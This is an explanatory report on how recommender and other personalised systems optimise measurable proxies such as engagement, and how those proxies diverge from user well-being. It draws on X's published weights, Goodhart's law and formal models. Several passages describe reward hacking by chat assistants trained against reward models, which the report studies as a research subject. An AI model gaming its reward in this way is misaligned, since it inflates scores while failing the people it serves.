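# Proxy objectives in personalised machine learning and how they diverge from the outcomes they stand for

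## How a personalised system uses a measurable objective in place of the outcome it is meant to serve

A personalised system is software that uses data about each person to choose what to show them or do for them. The most common kind is the recommender system, which picks posts, videos, songs or products from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Other examples are a health app that times its reminders to one user's habits and a chat assistant that adapts its answers to the person typing. People build these systems to achieve a target outcome, such as satisfaction, learning or better health. The software can rarely measure that outcome when it has to choose, so its makers tune it to increase a proxy objective. This is something they can measure in place of the target outcome, such as clicks, watch time or approval ratings.

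The proxy objective and the target outcome often rise together. Someone who watches a film to the end probably liked it more than someone who gave up after five minutes. But a change to the system can raise the proxy objective while the target outcome stays flat or falls. This report calls such a change a divergence. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls the underlying condition "functional misalignment", a structural mismatch between what algorithms optimise and what people want, need or value. She adds that nobody has to intend the mismatch, since the systems perform as designed.

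Companies sometimes replace the outcome with the proxy within a few lines. In Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description of how Facebook fills its feed, the company first says that it wants people to see "content you enjoy and find interesting". Two sentences later, it says that its models help to select "content you're most likely to engage with". Engagement, which is different from enjoyment, is the industry's word for signals of use, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. A signal is any user action or answer that the system records.

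### One choice, step by step

When someone opens a feed, the software first gathers candidates. On X, formerly Twitter, they come from two places, according to the README file (the explanatory text that accompanies code) that X published in May 2026. One component, Thunder, supplies posts from accounts the person follows, and another, Phoenix Retrieval, finds posts from everyone else. A prediction model, which X built on the design of the language model Grok, then estimates how likely this person is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a number, the ranking weight for that signal, and adds up the results:

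score = sum of (ranking weight × predicted probability)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top, subject to some filtering.

An invented example with two posts and two signals shows how much depends on the weights.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a like and a reply both count 1 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

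With equal weights, A ranks first. With replies weighted at 10, B ranks first by a wide margin, though any reply weight above 2 would put B ahead. The posts, the reader and the predictions are the same in both columns, so only the choice of objective changed the feed.

Errors of prediction are easy to confuse with errors of objective. A model makes an error of prediction when its probabilities do not match what people do, for instance when it gives a batch of posts a 5% chance of a reply and only 1% of them get one. Engineers can see this in their logs, and more data or a better model will reduce it. In an error of objective, the probabilities are right but the weighted sum still ranks the wrong post first. Suppose the reader, asked a day later, would be glad to have seen post A and sorry to have seen post B. With a weight of 10 on replies, the feed ranks B first. The logs do not reveal the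 error because they record the reply but not the reader's regret.

Better prediction does not correct a wrong objective and may make its effects worse. An inaccurate model fails to identify some of the posts that would draw an angry reply and ranks them low by accident, while a more accurate model misses fewer of them. Lerman argues that systems can predict each person's behaviour accurately and still serve that person badly. She bases this argument on earlier studies, does not test it with new data, and acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health is still disputed. The distinction between predicting people's behaviour and serving them well does not depend on that dispute, because it follows from arithmetic, as the example of the two posts shows.

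### The weights that X has published

X is the one large social network to have published real ranking weights, so its code is the best place to see a proxy objective written out. Twitter first released the formula in March 2023. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from a research centre at New York University, relayed a reading by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which one reply was worth 27 retweets. The company soon replaced the file. The revised version, as recorded in landian.news' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and by the trade outlet Social Media Today, gave a reply 13.5, apparently half its earlier weight, and the main positive terms ran as follows:

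score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(retweet) + 13.5 × P(reply) + 75 × P(reply that the author then engages with) + 12 × P(visit to the author's profile with a like or reply there) + 11 × P(click into the conversation with a like or reply there) + 10 × P(click into the conversation and a stay of two minutes or more)

The system offset these with a heavy penalty for predicted negative feedback, such as a reader marking a post "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* praised that penalty because it lets people improve their feeds by telling the system what they dislike. Under the 2023 weights, the invented post A scores 0.185 and post B scores 0.685.

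That formula is out of date. X published new code in January 2026, but researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) found it of little use for understanding the live feed. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026) reported that the release of 13 August 2026 added the configuration file with X's working weights. Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) reports the main values from a Business Insider analysis. X has kept changing the weights since. The only source for the latest values is Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by an X user who says he reads every release with the help of an AI model. Its figures date from after 24 November 2026, and nobody appears to have checked them. Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* has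 similar numbers from about a week earlier, but they probably came from the same user.

| Signal | 2023, revised | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 (unverified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 20 between people who follow each other |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Sharing by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 | 4 |
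| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |

A dash means that the accounts named above give no figure; the August penalty of −43.2 also comes from Mick.

Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight leaves the order of posts unchanged. A reply counted as much as 27 likes in 2023 and as much as 10 in August 2026, which is also the ratio in the invented example. Mick presents the "not interested" penalty as having grown, which is true in points, but the weight of a like grew too. The penalty fell from about 86 likes in August to 79, but rose from 2.2 link copies to 2.8, so whether X now gives more weight to its readers' dislikes depends on which action the penalty is compared with.

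An action's influence on a score depends on its probability as well as its weight, because the formula multiplies the two. People copy links far less often than they tap "like". A 0.1% chance of a copied link at weight 20 adds 0.02 to the score, the same as a 4% chance of a like at weight 0.5. The penalties have a stronger effect at the same probability. On Mick's figures, a predicted 0.13% chance of "not interested" is enough to cancel a 10% chance of a like.

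The full formula is longer than any of these lists. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, each with its own weight, while Mick counts 31 scores in the later code. Mick also notes that the public code is missing at least one switch that affects the final score, so an outsider cannot be sure which parts run.

### Three places where a proxy enters

The ranking weights are the most visible place, but there is one before them and one after.

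Before anyone sets the weights, a team chooses the training label, the recorded event that a model learns to predict. X's changes of October 2026 involved such labels. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that Elon Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. A team that picks "read to the end" as its label is deciding what counts as a good post. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* objects that a provocative claim or a heated argument can hold a reader as well as a useful explanation can. Chat assistants don't sort posts, but developers make the same substitution when they train them on users' approval ratings, using approval in place of the intended outcome, which is help.

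The launch metric comes after the weights. Companies use it to decide which changes to keep after A/B tests, randomised experiments in which groups of users get different versions of a system. It can override the other two. If a company tries fifty sets of weights and keeps whichever set raises time spent, then time spent is its objective, however sensible the weights look. Outsiders rarely learn what the launch metric is. With the October announcement, Musk shared a chart of daily "user active seconds" and celebrated what he said was exponential growth. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has independently verified the chart, and neither outlet reports that X uses this number to decide its launches.

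The training target, the ranking weights and the launch metric need not agree. A team can train its models on viewing time, give replies the most weight in the ranking, and keep whichever changes bring people back the next week, in which case the feed has no single objective. Anyone who wants to correct a divergence has to find out which of the three introduced it, because better weights will not last long if they lower the launch metric.

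### Why the makers of these systems accept a proxy

A personalised system uses a measurable objective partly because the outcome appears too late to guide its decisions. A feed must rank its posts in well under a second, but a reader's satisfaction with the service shows over weeks, a pupil's learning at the end of term, and a change in a patient's blood pressure after months of reminders. Few people report the outcome, either. Every scroll through a feed produces signals without extra effort from the user, whereas a survey interrupts, and most people ignore it.

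The hardest problem is attributing a person's satisfaction to particular posts. If someone sees 200 posts a day and answers one satisfaction survey a month, the company has one answer for 6,000 posts and cannot tell which of them led to it. A like is tied to one post, one person and one moment, which is the form of data needed for a prediction model.

An engineering post by Facebook (2021) gives the overarching objective as "creating the most long-term value for people", then explains how to combine predicted likes, comments and shares into a single value for each post. In its example, an imaginary user, Juan, sees a friend's running video above another friend's photo of a cocker spaniel because the model predicts he is more likely to like the video. No instrument could measure the long-term value the photo would have added to Juan's life. Facebook and YouTube have each replaced one proxy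 with another since their early years, but neither could do without one.

### How the proxy and the outcome come apart

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem before recommender systems existed. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Goodhart's law, as now commonly stated, is that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people make it a target. Later writers have divided the law into four variants according to why the measure stops tracking what it stands for.

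The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that people could use X's published code to game the system. When the August 2026 weights came out, Hutchinson's article on "key posting strategies" followed within four days, and in late November Kahawatungu was advising authors to write posts whose links people would want to copy. By then, according to Mick, the code contained labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X's own description said that a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this rule was active. Replies had been a sign of a good conversation, but once the formula rewarded them, X had to separate the replies worth counting from those that authors had fished for. Advice to authors is only indirect evidence of what they did, but X probably expected some of them to try "copy link bait", since it wrote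 a check for it.

Economists' terms are more useful than Goodhart's law for describing what a reader wants. A revealed preference is inferred from what a person does, while a stated preference is what the person says when asked. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, and Lerman objects that behaviour mixes fast, emotional reactions with slower judgement. The fast reactions are more frequent and more uniform across people, which makes them easier to predict, so a system that learns from behaviour tends to favour them. Stated preferences are also flawed, since many people describe the reader they would like to be.

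The choice of which behaviour to measure also matters. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed treated outrage as a sign of interest. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*, apparently about the same study, adds that posts from accounts people had chosen to follow matched their stated values, while the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify went against those values overall. Following an account is also a behaviour, but it is slower and more considered than an angry reply.

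Six routes lead from a reasonable proxy to a divergence:

- Selection on noise: a system that picks the highest scores out of many tends to pick items whose scores chance has inflated, so the winners deliver less than their scores promised.
- Omitted outcomes: the proxy covers only part of what matters, and the system gives up the rest, such as sleep or accuracy, wherever that buys a higher score.
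- Behaviour that misstates interest: people click on, answer and keep watching things that they would on reflection prefer not to have seen.
- Short horizons: a signal that arrives within seconds or days favours choices that pay at once and cost the user later.
- Feedback on users and suppliers: what the system shows alters what users come to like and what authors produce, so a link between proxy and outcome that held before the change may not hold after it.
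- Signals that mean different things for different people: the same action marks pleasure in one person and irritation in another, and a single weight counts both alike.

The first five can affect a system that shows everyone the same thing. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, which had no personalisation. People rated songs by unknown artists in a list ranked by earlier downloads. Early popularity led to more popularity, a song's popularity varied widely between identical settings, and its quality predicted its success poorly.

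Suppose four out of five readers reply to posts they enjoy, while the fifth, Ben, replies to posts that infuriate him. On a front page shared by everyone, Ben's replies add a little noise to a total that still mostly reflects what readers enjoy, but in a personalised feed they determine what he sees. The model correctly learns that he is likely to reply to infuriating posts, and the formula multiplies that probability by the same reply weight it uses for everyone, so his feed fills with them. An A/B test would still show the average reader better off, because four people gained and one lost.

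The probabilities in the formula vary from person to person, but the weights usually do not. To give Ben his own weight, the company would have to find out what his replies mean, which requires reports of the target outcome from Ben himself. The company uses a proxy because such reports are scarce. Ben can press "not interested", which helps teach the model what he does not want, and on Mick's figures X weights a predicted "not interested" about 79 times as heavily as a predicted like. However, he has to think of pressing it for each post while he is angry.

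## Mathematical results on noisy and incomplete proxies

Researchers have worked out in mathematical detail two of the six ways a proxy can diverge from its outcome, namely selection on noise and omitted outcomes. Noise alone mostly wastes effort, but optimising a proxy that omits outcomes can leave people worse off than they were before the optimisation.

### Selection on noise

Suppose a feed has 1,000 candidate posts. Each post has a true value to the reader, V, but the software can record only a proxy, M, which is the value plus an error, X:

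M = V + X

Let V and X be independent and normally distributed (on a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Posts are then worth 0 on average, and about two-thirds of them are worth between −1 and 1.

The best of 1,000 posts has a value of about 3.2 on average, the expected maximum of 1,000 draws from this distribution. The proxy has variance 2, so its standard deviation is the square root of 2, and the highest score is about 4.6 on average. Because value and error vary equally, each makes up half of a high score on average. The post that the feed picks therefore has an expected value of about 2.3, which is 0.9 less than the best post but more than the 0 expected from a post picked at random. Choosing from more candidates still helps, and with a million the expected value of the pick rises to about 3.4.

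Economists call this disappointment the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that it affects any system that chooses a policy by its predicted outcome. Choosing ranking weights by A/B test is one example. If a company tests fifty sets of weights, and their true effects vary as much as the measurement errors, the winner might show a gain of 3.2 points when its real gain is 1.6. The company should still launch the winner if the metric is worth raising, but it should not expect a gain of 3.2. A second test of the winner alone gives an unbiased estimate, because the new errors are independent of the ones that helped it win.

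When every post has the same amount of error, correcting for it shrinks all the scores by the same factor and doesn't change their order. The order changes when some scores are less certain than others, as when a new post has few views. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) proposes ranking items by the low end of the range in which their reward plausibly lies. An uncertain item then has to look much better than the others to reach the top. This makes items less likely to rank first because of a lucky error, but it doesn't help if the reward is the wrong thing to measure.

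### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring result above depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that value grows. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because one of them is extreme.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how the tail of a proxy's error affects selection by a cutoff score when the error is independent of value. If the error has a heavy tail (under a slightly strict definition) and value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected value of the items above the cutoff approaches the average of all items as the cutoff rises. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit.

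A numerical example shows how fast this can happen. V is as before, but the error now exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

| | Correlation of proxy with value | Expected value of top post in 1,000 | Expected value of top post in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal error | 0.71 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed error | 0.76 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The heavy-tailed proxy correlates better with value because its error has a variance of only 0.75, but it is much worse at identifying the best post. Among a million posts, the largest errors are around 100 while the highest value is about 5, so the errors determine which post ranks first.

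A correlation across all items is therefore weak evidence about the few at the top. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, offer a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of items than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 is enough for picking the top 49%, and 0.99 for the top 14%. A feed that shows 20 posts out of 2,000 is picking the top 1%, and would need a correlation of 0.99995 to do so safely. If the errors are normal instead, their limit at a correlation of 0.99 is about one item in fifty billion.

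If the error is independent of value, selection does no worse on average than picking at random, because a more valuable post always has at least as good a chance of being selected as a less valuable one. "Catastrophic" is therefore a strong word for the result. Selection can do worse than random only if the error depends on value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every item, but has its heaviest tail among the worst items. Selecting harder then lowers the expected value without limit. A feed would come close to this case if its most extreme prediction errors occurred on its most unpleasant posts.

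Dependence can cause trouble without heavy tails as well. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error is zero for very good and very bad items but large, normal and zero on average for middling ones. The highest scores then nearly all belong to middling items with lucky errors. On the other hand, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, showed that when value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error, selecting harder keeps raising value whatever the correlation between them. The share of a high score that is real value is

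(Var V + Cov) / (Var V + Var X + 2 Cov)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when value and error tend to rise together. With variances of 4 and 1, the share is 80% for independent errors and 71% for a covariance of 1. For a covariance of −1 it is 100%, because good items then have to overcome errors that work against them.

The best evidence on whether real proxies have heavy-tailed errors comes from chat assistants. Developers often train an assistant against a reward model, a second model that has learned from human ratings to score answers. They usually add a penalty for departing far from the original assistant's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty fail, because the assistant can behave as before almost all the time and, very rarely, produce an answer with a score that is far too high. They also examined the scores of two public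 reward models on tens of thousands of texts. Most of the results looked roughly normal and one was ambiguous, so the errors are probably light-tailed.

Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that pushing a reward model's score high enough lowers the true quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answers. If so, checking the tails of a proxy is not enough to show that it is safe to optimise.

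There is less evidence for feeds. A score like X's adds up probabilities multiplied by fixed weights, so it has a maximum and cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. A large weight on a rare action can still put a few posts far above the rest, which may have a similar effect over the range that matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommender that offers a user one number per round. The user says whether a higher or lower number would be better, and the recommender adjusts its next offer. The user's taste drifts towards what they have already seen, and the designers underestimate the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, predicted and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best version had 56,539.

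The formula for satisfaction probably causes much of that gap. It gives up to 100,000 points for a single near-perfect match, more than the best version earned in all hundred rounds, so a small misjudgement has huge effects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists noise as one of four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. In this case, called regressional Goodhart, selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The post with a score of 4.6 and a value of 2.3 is an example. The effect occurs with every inexact measure, but Garrabrant's earlier blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, describes it as by far the most benign of the four.

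In extremal Goodhart, strong selection on a proxy leads to conditions unlike those in which its link to the outcome was observed. A video service might find that people who watch for forty minutes an evening are happier with it than people who watch for ten. That doesn't show how happy people are when they watch for five hours, and a system tuned to raise watch time may produce some viewers who do. The designers may have fitted a straight line to the start of a curve, or the relationship may change once viewers start losing sleep. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply. Chat assistants face the same risk when training pushes them towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training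 data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that superficial features come to dominate the score for such answers.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Readers comment on posts that interest them, so comments are correlated with interest. If a company makes the comment box open automatically, comments may rise without any post becoming more interesting. Garrabrant points out that this problem disappears when one only selects existing items with a high proxy value. By that reasoning, redesigning the comment box is riskier than ranking posts by the comments they already have.

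The boundary is less clear when the score is learned. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model that gives higher scores to long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting by that score would yield longer answers that are no better, and in their experiments this effect would look just like regressional Goodhart.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with aims of its own, such as an author who ends every post with a question because replies raise a post's rank.

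The distinctions are useful mainly because each effect has a different remedy. A proxy more closely correlated with the goal reduces the regressional effect. For the extremal effect, Garrabrant recommends choosing an option with a high score but not the most extreme one available. An experiment can address the causal effect by checking whether raising the proxy also raises the goal. He suggests little against adversaries beyond keeping the proxy secret, an option X gave up when it published its weights.

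### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy with no noise can still fail if it covers only part of the outcome. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this. In the model, a designer wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but a constraint limits how much of them all can exist at once. The designer gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine raises it step by step as far as the constraint permits.

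Their main example is a feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the model limits the sum of the attributes' squares to at most 100. Diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer includes only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

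Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being, but give no starting values. The table shows one way the attributes could change from there, using invented starting values and the added assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
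| Start | 2 | 3 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 5 | 18.2 |
| Equal split | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the peak | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| Near the end | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Increasing the proxy at first raises the total, which reaches 20, the most that the constraint permits. The total then falls, but on this course it stays above its starting level until the proxy reaches about 13.2, nine-tenths of the way to its maximum. The total drops quickly near the end, losing almost 1.9 in the last step while the proxy gains 0.14.

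The utility in this model is the designer's and counts ad revenue as a benefit, which a user might not. Without ad revenue, the totals in the five rows are 16.2, 15, 12.1, 9 and 7.1, so every stage of the optimisation lowers such a user's utility, including the stage that raises the designer's to its maximum.

By Theorem 1, if the proxy rises whenever any of its attributes rises, and the optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so the optimisation would not have settled.

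That need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value might be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it becomes one. For every level of utility, however low, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which here means roughly that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds, full optimisation of any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy and some course of optimisation avoid the guaranteed loss. When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. The more ad revenue a feed already has, the less utility another unit adds compared with the utility lost elsewhere.

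The loss in the feed example is milder than in the theorem because the total stops falling at 14.1. The constraint is a sum of squares, which grows again when an attribute goes below zero, so pushing well-being into the negative would use up resources instead of freeing them. For the loss to be unlimited, lowering an attribute must always allow a higher proxy value under the constraint.

### How far the assumptions hold

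The model assumes that improving one attribute eventually means worsening another, which is true only once a system has used up its slack. A badly made feed might score 3 on all four attributes, for a total of 12. The squares of its scores add up to 36, well below the limit of 100, and fully optimising the same two-attribute proxy raises the total to 14.1. The designer is better off, even though the omitted attributes still end at zero. Removing spam might raise engagement and well-being together. A feed that engineers have tuned for years probably has fewer such improvements left.

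The theorems also place no limit on optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable machine that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. But with tight enough limits on the machine's capabilities, there is a proxy that improves on the starting point, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' law. Feeds have limited capabilities because they mostly rank what other people have made, and nobody can watch for more than 24 hours a day. But a company that keeps every change that raises its launch metric, year after year, applies far more optimisation pressure than any single ranking model.

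Designers can do most about the assumption that omitted attributes can fall far. Suppose the company in the example keeps diversity and well-being from falling below 4 each. Fully optimising the proxy then gives about 5.8 for each of the other two attributes and a total of 19.7, which is above the starting total and close to the maximum. Freezing diversity and well-being at their starting values is also safe, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in general, but here it gives only 18.3, barely above the starting total. Adding diversity to the proxy while leaving out well-being gives 17.3, which is below the starting total. In this example, a loose minimum on everything that matters works better than a more complete proxy that still omits one attribute, though the company has to be able to tell when well-being is approaching 4.

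### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the feed example, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start, the sensitivities are 0.25 for ad revenue, 0.17 for engagement quality, and 0.08 for both diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy contains the right two attributes, ad revenue and engagement quality. At the equal split, all four sensitivities are 0.1. Beyond that point, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivities, so a designer who kept the old proxy would be rewarding the wrong attributes.

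Their Theorem 3 states that, near the current state, any efficient increase in a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes also increases true utility. The designer can therefore let the machine run for a while, then stop it, recalculate the sensitivities and choose a new proxy. "Efficient" means that the machine lowers an omitted attribute only as far as the gain in the proxy requires. Without that condition, a machine could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off at once. The machine must also change things slowly relative to how often the designer reviews the proxy.

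If the designer can also hold every attribute outside the current proxy constant, repeated trades between the most and least sensitive attributes lead to the best possible state, which is the total of 20 in the example. The designer has to know when well-being has become the scarcer good, but left well-being out of the proxy because it was so hard to measure. Theorem 3 requires only a ranking of the attributes by sensitivity, so a rough periodic survey might be enough where measuring every post live would be impossible.

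### Applying the theorems to deployed systems

A company cannot infer that raising its proxy will raise satisfaction merely because the two correlate in its past data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that a correlation alone should not count as strong evidence that maximising a measure is safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a positive correlation does not show that maximising the proxy maximises the target, but that it does not follow that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse.

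No theorem can establish which case a particular feed is in, because that depends on how its errors are distributed at the top of the ranking, how much slack it has left, and how far the omitted outcomes have already fallen. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications, since their results depend on it. In the worked example, the proxy is 10 when the feed is at its best and 14 when the feed is worse than at the start. On a company's dashboard, that increase looks like progress. The company would have to measure diversity or well-being at both points, at least roughly, to detect the decline.

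## Models of users whose behaviour misstates their interests

The theorems on noisy and incomplete proxies take a post's value to the reader as given and describe what happens when a system optimises a poor measure of it. They do not explain why someone would keep watching videos they would rather not watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this behaviour and compares the user to a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may take the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment and refill it, which would be fine if it had held salad, but the guest is hoping that someone will move the chips out of reach.

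### A session with two decision-makers

The model divides the user in two. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" is reflective and looks ahead. The names come from psychology, but the model does not depend on the psychological theory behind them. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
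- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- W is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the time that one item takes.

While system 2 is interested, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this part of the session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The wait adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which brings system 2 nothing and costs W. Adding the two parts gives

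expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time that system 1 will waste. If the expected utility is negative, the user does not open it.

Let W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. The third column of the table shows how utility changes as p rises. The last column shows what utility would be if p had stayed at 0 and longer-lasting interest (a higher q) had lengthened the sessions instead.

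| p | Session length | Utility | Utility if a higher q had produced this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 | – |

A company that sees its average session grow from 5 items to 8 cannot tell whether its users' utility has risen to 8 or fallen to 2. An A/B test does not help, because it only measures session length more precisely. The problem does not depend on the company's motives, since the model assumes a platform that aims only to benefit its users. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a charitable outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed based on the user's activity would face the same problem.

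More detailed statistics on session length would not solve the problem. The numbers p and q affect the spread of session lengths in the same way, so content with q = 0.8 and p = 0.75 produces the same mix of short and long sessions as content with q = 0.75 and p = 0.8, even though the utility is 2 in one case and 0 in the other. The value of the items, v, has no effect on session length once the user has decided to visit. Raising v from 2 to 3 in the row with p = 0.75 would increase utility from 2 to 7 without lengthening the session.

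The last row describes users who quit "cold turkey". The company's figures look best just before these users leave, and earlier session lengths don't predict their departure.

### When engagement and utility rise together and then part

In practice, content that appeals more to impulse is often more enjoyable on reflection too. Kleinberg and colleagues model this by letting v rise with p. The table below uses v = 2 + 0.8p and keeps the other numbers the same.

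| p | v | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.896 | 2.72 | 13.6 | 0 |

In this example of extremal Goodhart, the company is right to treat engagement as a sign of utility for sessions of up to 6 items. Beyond that, every increase in engagement leaves the user worse off, and at the highest engagement the user gains nothing by visiting.

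Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most useful, either it has a higher p or it holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second case involves no impulse. A person who wants to fix a tap might need one short video, but a series of ten would keep them on the platform longer. With p = 0, for example, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 while v falls from 2 to 1.3 doubles the session from 5 items to 10 and cuts utility from 5 to 3.

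They also prove that engagement is a good guide to utility if no content has a high p and all of it has about the same value per item. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1, v always lies between 1.95 and 2.05, and the user's best session lasts 5 items. Their bound then limits the utility lost by maximising engagement to about 0.7, compared with a best possible utility of about 5. A library of lectures of similar quality might meet these conditions, but a video service that carries both lectures and celebrity gossip probably doesn't.

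### Extra evidence that a company could collect

A company can estimate p by asking users how long they want to stay. In the first table, a user facing p = 0.75 wants 5 items and consumes 8, and the 3 unwanted items equal p/(1 − p). Minimising unwanted use would be a mistake, though, because in the second table utility is 5 at p = 0, where there is no unwanted use, and 6 at p = 0.5.

Suggested breaks provide another test. A break gives system 2 a chance to end the session, so it has little effect on people who are still interested and a large effect on people who stay only on impulse. If many users leave at the break, p is probably high. The company could also compare types of content. If autoplay lengthens viewing of gossip videos much more than viewing of science videos, gossip probably has the higher p.

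Session length does not show how many users stop visiting. Suppose W varies evenly between 0.5 and 2 across users, instead of being 1 for everyone. As p rises from 0 to 0.75 in the first example, sessions lengthen from 5 items to 8 for the users who stay, but half of all users leave because they have better things to do. Total viewing falls by a fifth. A company that judged the change by time per session would keep it, while one that used total time would reject it. Total time is not always a safe measure either, because with W = 1 for everyone it would keep rising until everyone quit at once.

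The same reasoning applies to how many options a screen offers. More options give system 2 a better choice but also make it more likely that one of them attracts system 1. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of attracting it, a row of five has a 67% chance. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement tended to peak at a higher number of options than was best for the user. They also found an opposite case, in which a user with more options became pickier, stayed for less time and was better off.

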